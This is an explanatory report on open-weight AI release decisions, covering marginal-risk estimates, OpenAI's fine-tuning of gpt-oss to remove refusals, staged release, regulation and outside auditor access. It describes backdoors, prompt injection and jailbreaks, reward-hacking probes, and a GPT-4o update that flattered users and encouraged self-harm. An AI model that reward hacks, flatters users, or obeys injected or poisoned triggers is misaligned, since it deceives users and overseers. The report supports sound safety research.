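They then worked through two cases. For finding flaws in software, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers had used automatic tools for years, defenders could use the same models, and the provider of a closed model would struggle to tell a criminal's request from a security researcher's. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable. People could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and share the fine-tuned models with others who had no technical skill. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, while the developers of closed models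 could enforce at least some limits.

The estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Open models have since become far better at hacking, so the estimate needs redoing. An estimate of marginal risk is valid only for a particular date and kind of misuse.

Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that the alternative to an open model is a perfectly guarded closed one. For example, Qi and colleagues had removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

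### The US report of 2024

In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of powerful models with public weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report on 30 July 2024. It advised the government to monitor open-weight models for risks but not to restrict the ones then available (NTIA, 2024).

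NTIA's *Background* chapter sets three conditions for calling a risk marginal. The risk must be greater for models with public weights than for closed ones. It must also be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from less powerful AI models. And it must be risk that future releases would add to the risk from models already available. The last condition is practical, because nobody can withdraw published weights and a restriction works best on future models. But it also means each release raises the baseline for the next one. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

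In 2024, NTIA found little firm evidence of marginal risk. According to its *Public Safety* chapter, no existing model, open or closed, helped people with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons more than information on the internet did. Knowing how to design a weapon might not be the main obstacle, since making one also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA considered the marginal risk from hacking unclear, because free attack tools were already common and hackers might not bother to replace methods that worked. It thought the largest near-term risk might be help with phishing and other deception.

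NTIA considered three policies: restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the risks while building the ability to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It rejected restrictions for the time being because they would hamper research and prevent the government from gathering the evidence it lacked. It also rejected accepting or promoting openness, because that would have left the government poorly placed to understand or respond to new risks.

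NTIA chose a policy under which the government would collect evidence on each risk, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Possible actions ranged from better email filters to requiring a licence before release or banning the publication of certain weights. An appendix gives an example for weapons, in which officials should consider restricting a class of models, or the materials involved, if a person with a master's degree could use such a model to make a weapon from materials that specialist suppliers sell without legal restrictions. NTIA meant this only to illustrate the procedure and left the real thresholds to experts.

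NTIA acknowledged a weakness in its plan. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence for restricting a model might arrive only after its release. NTIA proposed testing leading closed models to preview what open ones would soon be able to do. It called the gap between closed and open models the "policymaking runway". That gap is now about four months for general ability and perhaps six or seven for hacking, which leaves very little time to write and enforce a rule. NTIA also admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks and respond effectively.

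The report's finding on weapons was also out of date within a year. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its closed ChatGPT Agent as capable of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

By then US policy had changed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that President Trump revoked the order behind the report in January 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, strongly endorsed open models and argued that they had "geostrategic" value, FedScoop reported. The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* adds that the plan gave NTIA, which had recommended monitoring, the task of encouraging small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. CAISI has continued some government testing of open models. It assessed the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 in 2026, but only after the weights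 were public.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025, after delaying it in July for more safety tests. Developers had usually judged the safety of open models by how often the models refused harmful requests. Refusal rates are a poor measure of safety when anyone can remove a model's refusals, so OpenAI attacked its own model before releasing it.

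OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions the company wanted to answer. The first, about the model's absolute danger, was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model until it reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model reaches "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

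Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's most effective training methods to make one version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests. They then trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, and let them use tools such as a web browser. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

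The researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and one closed model, OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below the High level. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to get an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from o3 with jailbreaks.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
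|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting procedures not found online | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |
| Average of four outside biology tests | About equal | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
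| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints | Not compared |

The non-profit organisation SecureBio helped run the four outside tests.

Refusals can make a model's test score much lower than its ability. On the long-answer test, human experts score about 20%. The model OpenAI intended to publish scored about zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version beat the experts. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and from better use of the browser.

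Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking. Even before fine-tuning, the model had never refused the hacking tests, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Several other ways of boosting its score added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but making them on a live system would probably attract attention.

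OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

### How good the test was

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm as a test before release. OpenAI used better methods than most attackers have, so few attackers are likely to soon make the model more harmful than OpenAI did.

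Some of the study's shortcuts made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. If a rival still matched gpt-oss, that was good evidence that releasing gpt-oss added little risk.

The case was weaker on hacking because Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's, so they did not measure how much risk it added beyond other open models. OpenAI relied instead on the absolute result, which was reassuring at the time because no model it tested could break into the simulated networks without help.

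The claim that gpt-oss was safe in biology because it was no better than o3 depends on how far o3 was from the High level. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and described o3 as close to that level. In OpenAI's earlier set of four biology tests, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all but the one about errors in laboratory procedures, so METR looked especially closely at how well that test worked. An early version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested the models.

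METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of the six most urgent. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see the model's scores but don't know which scores would have stopped the release.

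The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review. METR says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI had it remove a comparison with an earlier draft of the study.

### A baseline that rises with every release

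A series of releases can pass a marginal-risk test even if the same total increase in risk would be unacceptable in a single step. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on a benchmark, that the best open model scores 50, and that developers agree to publish a model only if it scores no more than 3 points above the best open model. If each release scores 3 points higher than the last, every release meets the rule, and the tenth reaches 80.

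Wallace and colleagues recognized this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI did so by using the High level, which should not change when a competitor publishes a better model. But a limit that only the developer can see gives the public little protection, since outsiders can't tell whether the developer has changed it.

Özcan and colleagues criticised OpenAI's decision for resting on a "moving target" and on the company's internal rules, without outside oversight. METR's review was a form of outside scrutiny, but METR had no say in the decision. Özcan and colleagues also pointed out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

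Those releases support OpenAI in one respect, because attackers would soon have had a model about as good even if it had held gpt-oss back. But DeepSeek and Alibaba could have justified their own releases the same way, by pointing to gpt-oss. This is why Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to choose a rule for the whole field instead of asking what their own release would change.

The baseline has since risen a lot, especially for hacking. In August 2025 the models OpenAI tested failed on simple simulated networks. A year later GLM-5.3 could sometimes build a complete attack on a known browser flaw. gpt-oss probably adds almost nothing to the hacking ability of open models now, even if it added something in 2025, but the total risk from open models has grown.

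### Later modifications and permanent release

A developer has to test a model by a deadline, but attackers can keep improving it for years after it is published. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple. They also did not try to restore the material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data, which might have made the model more capable. Someone may later find a better training method or write better software for running the model, and either would make it more capable without OpenAI releasing anything new.

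OpenAI's test also did not cover attackers who start from a version of the model that someone else has already improved. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for honest purposes and publishes the result, which might be much better at biology than the original.

It also did not measure how useful gpt-oss would be for attacking other models. NTIA had mentioned this danger in 2024, and the *ContextualJailbreak* experiments later confirmed it for gpt-oss. Tests of a model's biology or hacking capabilities can't detect this danger.

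A developer that discovers such a mistake in a closed model can withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss in the same way, since people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. The same testing error can therefore do more lasting harm with an open model, which is a good reason to require a larger margin of safety before publishing weights.

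### Replies from advocates of openness

Many advocates of open models accept marginal risk as the right measure and argue that the evidence favours release. In comments to NTIA, the software company GitHub wrote that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions. Databricks, another software company, thought developers should be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level" because the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks.

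A developer that withholds a model to prevent a small risk gives up these benefits, which are considerable. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an open model lets its users decide what it may do, instead of leaving that to the developer alone. Scientists can repeat an experiment on an open model years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed ones. Hospitals and banks can use an open model without sending confidential data to its developer.

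Advocates also argue that governments can often prevent the harm at a later stage. A would-be attacker with a good biology model still needs materials, and a website can remove fake sexual images whatever software produced them. NTIA agreed that such measures would often reduce risk more than limits on weights would. The argument is strong where an attack depends on physical supplies or a few large platforms, but weaker for hacking, where an attacker may need little besides the model and a computer.

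The two sides differ most on what to do when the evidence is poor. NTIA wanted substantial evidence of risk before the government restricted a release, so a model with little evidence either way could be released. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues want credible evidence that the risks are manageable before a developer releases a model, so the same model would be held back. They argue that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far doesn't show that open models are safe, because the first clear sign of a dangerous model might be an attack.

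Measuring marginal risk more precisely would narrow this disagreement but not settle it. Kapoor and colleagues say their method is not a complete guide to release decisions. It provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its added risk, and it covers only the kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of.

### Partial access before the weights

Staged release lets a developer gather evidence before the decision becomes permanent. OpenAI did this in 2019 by publishing smaller versions of GPT-2 first. Most current proposals would instead give testers limited access to the full model, so that they can study the abilities the developer intends to publish.

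A developer planning to publish a model's weights could first offer the model through an API with a fine-tuning service. Providers normally try to block harmful training examples, but Casper and colleagues suggest that this developer might not want to, because it would learn more by watching how people try to misuse the model. Attackers would then have little reason to disguise their data. The developer could also delete the altered copies, which it can't do after publication. However, a careful attacker might wait for the weights, so little misuse during the trial would be weak evidence of safety.

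Casper and colleagues also discuss technical ways to share only part of a model. In a split deployment, some of the model's layers run on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server. The user can't run the whole model alone, but the two machines have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the layers on the server. In small models this is easy if the server's part is small, but nobody knows how hard it would be in large models.

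Another proposal would make the weights run only on approved, secure hardware, but many smaller developers could not afford that hardware. Encryption could in theory let people hold a model but use it only with the developer's help. Current methods handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and the leading open models are tens of thousands of times larger. For now, developers who want a trial period have to rely on APIs and selected testers.

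### The November 2026 framework

In 2026, Z.ai let approved security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights last. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, present this as an example for other developers. They work for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, so the example comes partly from the company itself.

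The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a model in the green zone if the risk would stay broadly acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards or fine-tuned it for harm. In the yellow zone, the developer should limit access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones. An ability that is tolerable behind an API, where the provider can monitor and ban users, may be too dangerous in a model that anyone can alter. They recommend judging the model by what a well-resourced attacker could make of it, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. The threshold also depends on how well society can withstand the harm. Better screening of DNA orders, for example, could make it safer to publish a model with extensive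 knowledge of biology.

Tse and colleagues would have developers test a model most intensively if it is better than the best closed models, and allow lighter measures if it is well below them. This can create the same problem as OpenAI's comparison with other open models. When closed models improve, an open model can move into a group with lighter requirements even though an attacker can do as much with it as before. The framework's red lines partly correct for this because they describe unacceptable outcomes directly. Tse and colleagues also advise developers to review periodically whether many small increases in risk have added up.

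But they leave it to each developer to combine these considerations in an overall judgement, so two developers could follow the framework honestly and reach opposite decisions about the same model. OpenAI gave METR a similar answer when METR asked for clear criteria.

The GLM-5.3 release also shows the limits of a trial period. Security partners had time to prepare, but the model's safeguards were still easy to bypass once the weights were public. A staged release that ends with public weights can delay misuse and help defenders prepare for it, but to prevent it, the developer would have to be willing to stop before the last stage.

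### Laws and government policy

The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some of its requirements, unless they are general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, providers of such models should evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft and tampering, whether or not the weights are public. Özcan and colleagues explain that the Code emphasises safeguards before release and clear warnings to people who build on a model, because developers can't easily monitor it after publishing it.

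Tse and colleagues add that someone who modifies a model can become its provider under the Code if the changes significantly affect the model's abilities or systemic risk. A company that retrains an open model for biology could therefore take on duties under the Code. The rule will have less effect on people who remove safeguards and upload the result anonymously.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI also apply to both open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, the rules mainly cover content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less on dangerous abilities. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable American rules specifically on open-weight models. They proposed a common system of tiers for all developers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In the highest tiers, only verified users might get the weights, and only for approved purposes.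 No government has adopted such a system, so if one company withholds a model as too dangerous, another can still publish a similar one.

According to FedScoop, the US AI Action Plan of 2025 called for leading American open models and suggested that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research. More capable American open models would give companies and researchers another choice, but attackers could download them too.

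## Whether open weights help defenders as much: the comparison with open-source software

Defenders can download the same weights as attackers. Many advocates of open models argue that this makes the models safer, just as publishing source code lets programmers find and fix flaws in software. Researchers have learned a lot about AI security by studying open weights. But in an October 2026 review, Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich conclude that openness does not give models the same security benefits it gives software, largely because developers can't reliably repair a model once its weights are public.

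### How open models help defenders

Researchers learned much of what they know about the weaknesses of language models by studying open-weight models and then applying their findings to closed ones. Arditi and colleagues, for example, could find the refusal direction only because they could read and alter the internal states of open models. Providers of closed models can use such discoveries too, so their models get some of the security benefit of open weights.

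Defenders also find open models useful as tools. Hugging Face's staff used one to analyse the attack of July 2026 after commercial models refused to help. Closed models can also become unavailable for other reasons. Zingg and colleagues note that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. A defender with a copy of an open model can keep using it as long as they have the hardware.

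### What an auditor can learn from the weights

An audit is a structured test of an AI system for risks. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access. At the time, outside auditors of the leading closed models could mostly just send inputs and read outputs. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input-output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

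Tests of outputs can prove that a model sometimes fails, but they can't prove that it never does. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a fraction *f* of requests. The chance that *n* random tests all miss the problem is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

About 5% of the time, 3,000 tests will produce no failures even if *f* is one in 1,000. An auditor who sees none can therefore be fairly confident only that *f* is below one in 1,000. A service that answers ten million requests a day could still give nearly 10,000 dangerous answers a day. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random.

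An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for rare failures. Casper and colleagues cited the 2023 transfer attacks as evidence of how well this works. This part of their argument is weaker now that attackers have broken so many defences without the weights. But gradient searches often produce gibberish that a person would be unlikely to try, so an auditor who searches both with and without gradients will find more kinds of failure.

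An auditor can also alter a model's internal states directly instead of looking for a text that would alter them. If the model behaves safely after every alteration the auditor tries, that is evidence that it would behave safely on many texts, including some that nobody has thought of. But the method can raise false alarms, because some altered states may not correspond to any text a user could write.

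With the weights, an auditor can also check what information a model has. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who sees only outputs can compare the model's answers to users who call themselves conservative or liberal. An auditor with the weights can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to identify the user's politics from the model's internal states. If no probe can do this, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. If one can, the model has the information, but the auditor still doesn't know whether the model uses it. A capable model will probably have the information, so this test may seldom provide evidence against sycophancy.

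Probes can be more useful for spotting bad behaviour as it happens. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, describes probes that detect reward hacking (cheating to earn a high score). It found a clear internal signal that accompanied the cheating, and says the probes are efficient enough to monitor models in real time. A provider can run such probes on a closed model without publishing anything, but whoever builds them needs access to the model's internal states.

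Finally, an auditor with the weights can fine-tune a model to reveal abilities that its refusals hide, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### Four differences between models and software

The security argument for open-source software, often called the "many eyes" principle, is that if enough people review a program independently, someone will easily find each flaw. The evidence for this is mixed even for software. Zingg and colleagues cite a study that found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of their flaws. Some flaws in open programs went unnoticed for years, although anyone could have read the code.

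The review considers models whose developers publish the training data and training code as well as the weights, which gives outsiders the most to examine. OLMo, from the American institute Ai2, and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 are examples. Most well-known open-weight models, including Llama 4 and the Kimi K2 family, come without their training data.

#### Nobody can repeat the training exactly

Programmers can often rebuild a program from its published source code and compare the result, bit by bit, with the version the developer distributes. If the two match, the program came from that code. Nobody can do this with a large language model, because training it again would be extremely expensive and would almost certainly produce different weights.

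Rounding is one reason. Computer chips add many numbers at the same time, and the order can vary from run to run. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but they build up over a long training run.

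A dishonest developer could therefore publish harmless data and train the model on something else. The published data may also contain poisoned documents that create a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. A few such documents can be enough, and the training data is far too large for anyone to check thoroughly. Even if a reviewer found them, the developer could say that somebody else had planted them on the web.

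This difference matters mainly to users deciding whether to trust a developer. It doesn't give extra help to someone who wants to misuse the model. Publishing the weights also solves one problem of trust, because an API provider could switch models without telling users, while users who run their own copy know that nobody has replaced it.

#### Models are hard to patch

Most software patches change only a few lines of code, but model developers have no equally simple and reliable way to fix a flaw. They can try to remove it with fine-tuning or unlearning, but sometimes this only hides it better. Only retraining the model from scratch is certain to remove the flaw, and that costs too much to do after every discovery. Even a model trained on harmless data can produce unsafe answers, because it composes new text.

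A developer with a good fix would still have trouble distributing it. There is no established system for updating models that people run themselves, and someone who runs one offline may never hear of the new version. If a company has fine-tuned the old version, the update may not work with its changes or may break its product.

#### The victims are often not the users

A flaw in software usually harms the people or companies that run it, or their customers, so those running it have a good reason to install the patch. The maker can also show warnings or stop the program from working until they do. But someone who runs a model and jailbreaks it to get help with a weapon doesn't want the flaw fixed, and may harm people who have never used the model.

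#### The weights are hard to interpret

Programmers usually write code so that other people can read and maintain it. Researchers can't read a model's weights in the same way or work out from them everything the model will do. To look for a particular kind of flaw, they often have to build a detector for it, which few people know how to do. In theory, someone can plant a backdoor that is provably undetectable even to people with full access to the weights.

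Attackers face part of the same difficulty. Someone who poisons training data can't be sure in advance how the finished model will behave.

### A software flaw and a jailbreak, step by step

The table uses invented numbers to compare what happens after a researcher finds a flaw in a program with what happens after a researcher finds a jailbreak for an open-weight model.

| Step | Flaw in a program used by 10,000 companies | Jailbreak in a model downloaded by 10,000 people |
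|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A researcher finds a way to steal the companies' data and tells the maker | A researcher finds an input that makes the model help with a weapon and tells the developer |
| Repair | The maker changes a few lines and removes the flaw | The developer fine-tunes the model so that this input usually fails, though similar ones may still work |
| Distribution | The maker sends out an automatic update | The developer posts a new version that people can choose to download |
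| Installation | 9,500 companies install it to protect themselves | 9,950 people switch; the 50 who want to misuse the model keep the old copy |
| Remaining danger | Attackers can still steal data from 500 companies | The same 50 people can still use the jailbreak to harm others |

If *N* companies run the program and a share *a* of them install the patch, *N*(1 − *a*) remain exposed, so every installation helps. In the model example, the danger did not fall even though 99.5% of users switched.

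The 50 people also have little need for the jailbreak, since they can remove the model's refusals. Zingg and colleagues therefore doubt that making an open model harder to jailbreak will necessarily improve security. They argue that before releasing a model, a developer should test it on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it.

If the same jailbreak worked on a closed model, the victims would again be people other than the user, and the model would be just as hard to repair. But the provider could add a filter or retire the old version, and users would have no copy to go back to. In this example, attackers benefit mostly from having a permanent copy, and much less from being able to examine the weights.

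Prompt injection is closer to the software case. If a hidden instruction on a product page makes a company's shopping agent buy the wrong thing, the company bears the loss, so it has a reason to install a better version of the model. The fix may be unreliable, and attackers can practise on the new weights as soon as the developer publishes them, but even a partial fix reduces the risk to each company that installs it.

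### How strong the conclusion is

Zingg and colleagues conclude that attackers currently have the advantage in jailbreaks and prompt injection, mainly because flaws are hard to patch and attackers can keep a vulnerable version. They add that finding a flaw now depends largely on how much computing power someone uses, and that attackers may be willing to use more because they profit directly.

These arguments fit with Shevlane and Dafoe's point that openness helps defenders only if a solution exists and people can spread it. But the review relies on other researchers' experiments and does not measure how large the attackers' advantage is, which it leaves to future work. It also acknowledges that attacks without the weights already succeed often, which limits how much the weights can add. Gradient attacks have had mixed results against closed models, so the case that weights help attackers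 is strongest for attacks on the open model itself.

The evidence on other threats is less one-sided. Having the weights makes it only slightly easier to tell whether a particular document was in a model's training data, and such attacks are generally weak on large models that haven't been fine-tuned. Some detectors of poisoned models use the weights and others don't, but both kinds often miss poisoning that doesn't depend on a trigger.

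Openness more clearly helps defenders check the ordinary code that developers publish alongside a model. Researchers have found malicious scripts packaged with models on Hugging Face, and anyone can read such scripts and report them. But publishing a developer's training-data filter may help attackers write poisoned documents that pass it. This is a particular concern because filtering is one of the few safeguards that can still work after a model's weights are released.

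The conclusion also depends on current tools. In attested training, a developer would train a model inside a secure part of the hardware, which would sign a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. Users could then check the record against what the developer published. They would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. So far researchers have demonstrated attested training only for small models and for fine-tuning.

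If attested training worked for the largest models, it would mostly solve the problem of proving how a developer trained them. It would not make the models easier to patch or give attackers a reason to update. A reliable way to repair models would help more, but only for versions published afterwards or for users who want the repair.

The comparison changes when defenders use a model to look for flaws in other software, because ordinary patches can fix those flaws. The review's strongest arguments are about flaws in the model itself, so they don't show whether open models help attackers or defenders more in hacking.

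### Letting outsiders study a closed model

Developers can give defenders access to a model's internals without publishing its weights. Shevlane suggested that outsiders could send code for the developer to run. Casper and colleagues add that the developer could first give these outsiders a mock version of the model to develop their tests on.

This is difficult to do safely, because an auditor who got enough internal states and the results of multiplying those states by the weights might be able to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers should be able to object to particular requests and have someone settle the dispute.

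The auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them in advance could train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect both sides.

Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which are normal in financial auditing, would further reduce the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass knowledge to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

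### The evaluators who joined Anthropic and OpenAI

In practice, developers have usually given evaluators much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often have limited model access, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

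METR's work shows how much the terms can vary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API on 38 difficult software tasks, which weren't hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published a review based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

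On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company gave six people equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, but could require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

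Three weeks later, METR released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on points they could have checked if the evidence had been public.

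OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

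### Whether the access includes weights

Employee-like access doesn't necessarily include the weights, since a company can keep them from most of its own staff. Outsiders therefore can't tell from Anthropic's phrase whether METR can compute gradients on Claude or fine-tune it.

OpenAI's description is more specific but still ambiguous. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company lists "model checkpoints" among the resources assessors may receive, depending on their task. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Access to one could mean having the file, being allowed to run calculations on it, or only being allowed to send it inputs.

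The plans for each assessor suggest that most will get something less than white-box access:

- Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, so it will need at least their internal states. This is the clearest case of access beyond outputs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.
- METR will sample from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Sampling means collecting a model's outputs, which doesn't require the assessor to see the weights.
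- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to investigate whether models try to undermine their developer's control. They will get selected models and checkpoints, along with the tools and computing power for their own tests.
- Transluce will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists raw reasoning, records of earlier training runs and internal evaluations, but not weights. It describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

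None of these terms explicitly allows an assessor to take away a copy of the weights. Keeping the weights on the developer's computers protects the models from leaks, and an auditor can compute gradients there without a copy. But the developer then decides which calculations to allow. For example, Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, and OpenAI can refuse.

Embedded evaluators can also learn things that the weights don't show. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on whether a company monitors its models properly and how it responds to warnings, and someone who downloads an open model learns little about either.

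The main drawback is that far fewer people can examine the model. OpenAI has to approve Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, although the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive its full findings. Other researchers can't repeat such tests, though they could with an open model.

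Auditors of a closed model face two of the same difficulties as users of an open one. Zingg and colleagues point out that an auditor who approves the training data and code still can't prove that they produced the model the company is running. Auditors also find the weights no easier to interpret than users of an open model do. But if auditors find a flaw, the company can still restrict or withdraw the model.

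The OpenAI pilots had just begun by early December 2026, so it is too soon to tell how well they work. Transluce plans to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.
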